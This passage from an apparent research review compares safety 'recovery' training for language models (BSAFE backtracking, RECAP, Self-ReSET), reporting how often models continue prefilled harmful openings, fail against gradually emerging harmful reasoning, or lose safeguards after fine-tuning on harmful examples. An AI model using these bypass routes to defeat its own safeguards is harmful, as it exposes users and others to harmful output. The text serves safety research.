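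Other methods transferred even less. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 9B on responses that began helpfully and then turned toxic. The instruction-tuned model continued the toxic text in 52 percent of cases, and a version trained to reset did so in 45 percent. The paper's own method, which teaches the model to return to the start of the toxic passage and replace only that passage, reduced the rate to 9 percent, but its training data contained the same kind of failure as the test.

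RECAP generalized better. It worked about equally well when the flawed reasoning in training came from a different model family. On five types of attack not used in training, the Llama-based model gave safe answers 79 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 52 to 71 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Peng and colleagues also replaced all of the model's reasoning, so that it had to answer immediately, with no chance to correct the reasoning first. After RECAP, the model still answered safely 98.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.3 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. RECAP must therefore have taught it more than a habit of writing corrections. This is some of the best evidence that recovery training more broadly changes how a model responds to bad text.

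But *Self-ReSET* reports a kind of bad reasoning from which models trained with RECAP rarely recovered. When the harmful intent emerged gradually from reasonable-looking steps, two such models answered safely only 2.0 and 10.5 percent of the time. The rates with Self-ReSET were much higher, at 23.5 and 37 percent, but the models still failed in most cases. Recovery apparently depends on the text being recognizably harmful. When a model has begun to continue a user's short story or technical specification, the text may not be recognizably harmful, and none of these experiments tested that kind of reversion.

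### Recovery after further training

Fine-tuning can quickly undo ordinary safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six updates. The largest changes were in the first few tokens of its responses.

Recovery training seems to help against milder fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless instructions and then gave it harmful requests. The ordinary model gave harmful answers to 21.4 percent of them, compared with 4.4 percent for the version trained with Qi's recovery examples. That version stayed safer overall, but the test didn't include harmful openings, so it doesn't show whether the model could still recover after starting a harmful answer.

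Sel and colleagues more directly tested the ability to backtrack. They fine-tuned their backtracking version of Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful examples, with one of two safeguards in the training loss. One limited changes to the opening tokens of a response, and the other limited changes wherever the model was likely to produce a backtracking token.

With the first safeguard, the model gave harmful responses to only 5.3 percent of ordinary harmful requests. When the answer already had a harmful opening, the rate was 80.3 percent, compared with 5.7 percent before the fine-tuning and 82.3 percent for the pretrained model. With the second safeguard, the rate after a harmful opening was 7.7 percent.

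These results strongly suggest two separate safeguards, one at the start of a response and one later in it. Fine-tuning left the first mostly intact but disabled the second unless the training loss specifically protected it. However, the harmful examples also taught the model to write harmful text. Without a control that had never learned to do so, the return to the pretrained model's rate doesn't prove that the old behavior had survived post-training unchanged.

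RECAP and Self-ReSET have the strongest evidence of broad recovery, but their main experiments don't include further training, so nobody has yet reported whether the recovery lasts.
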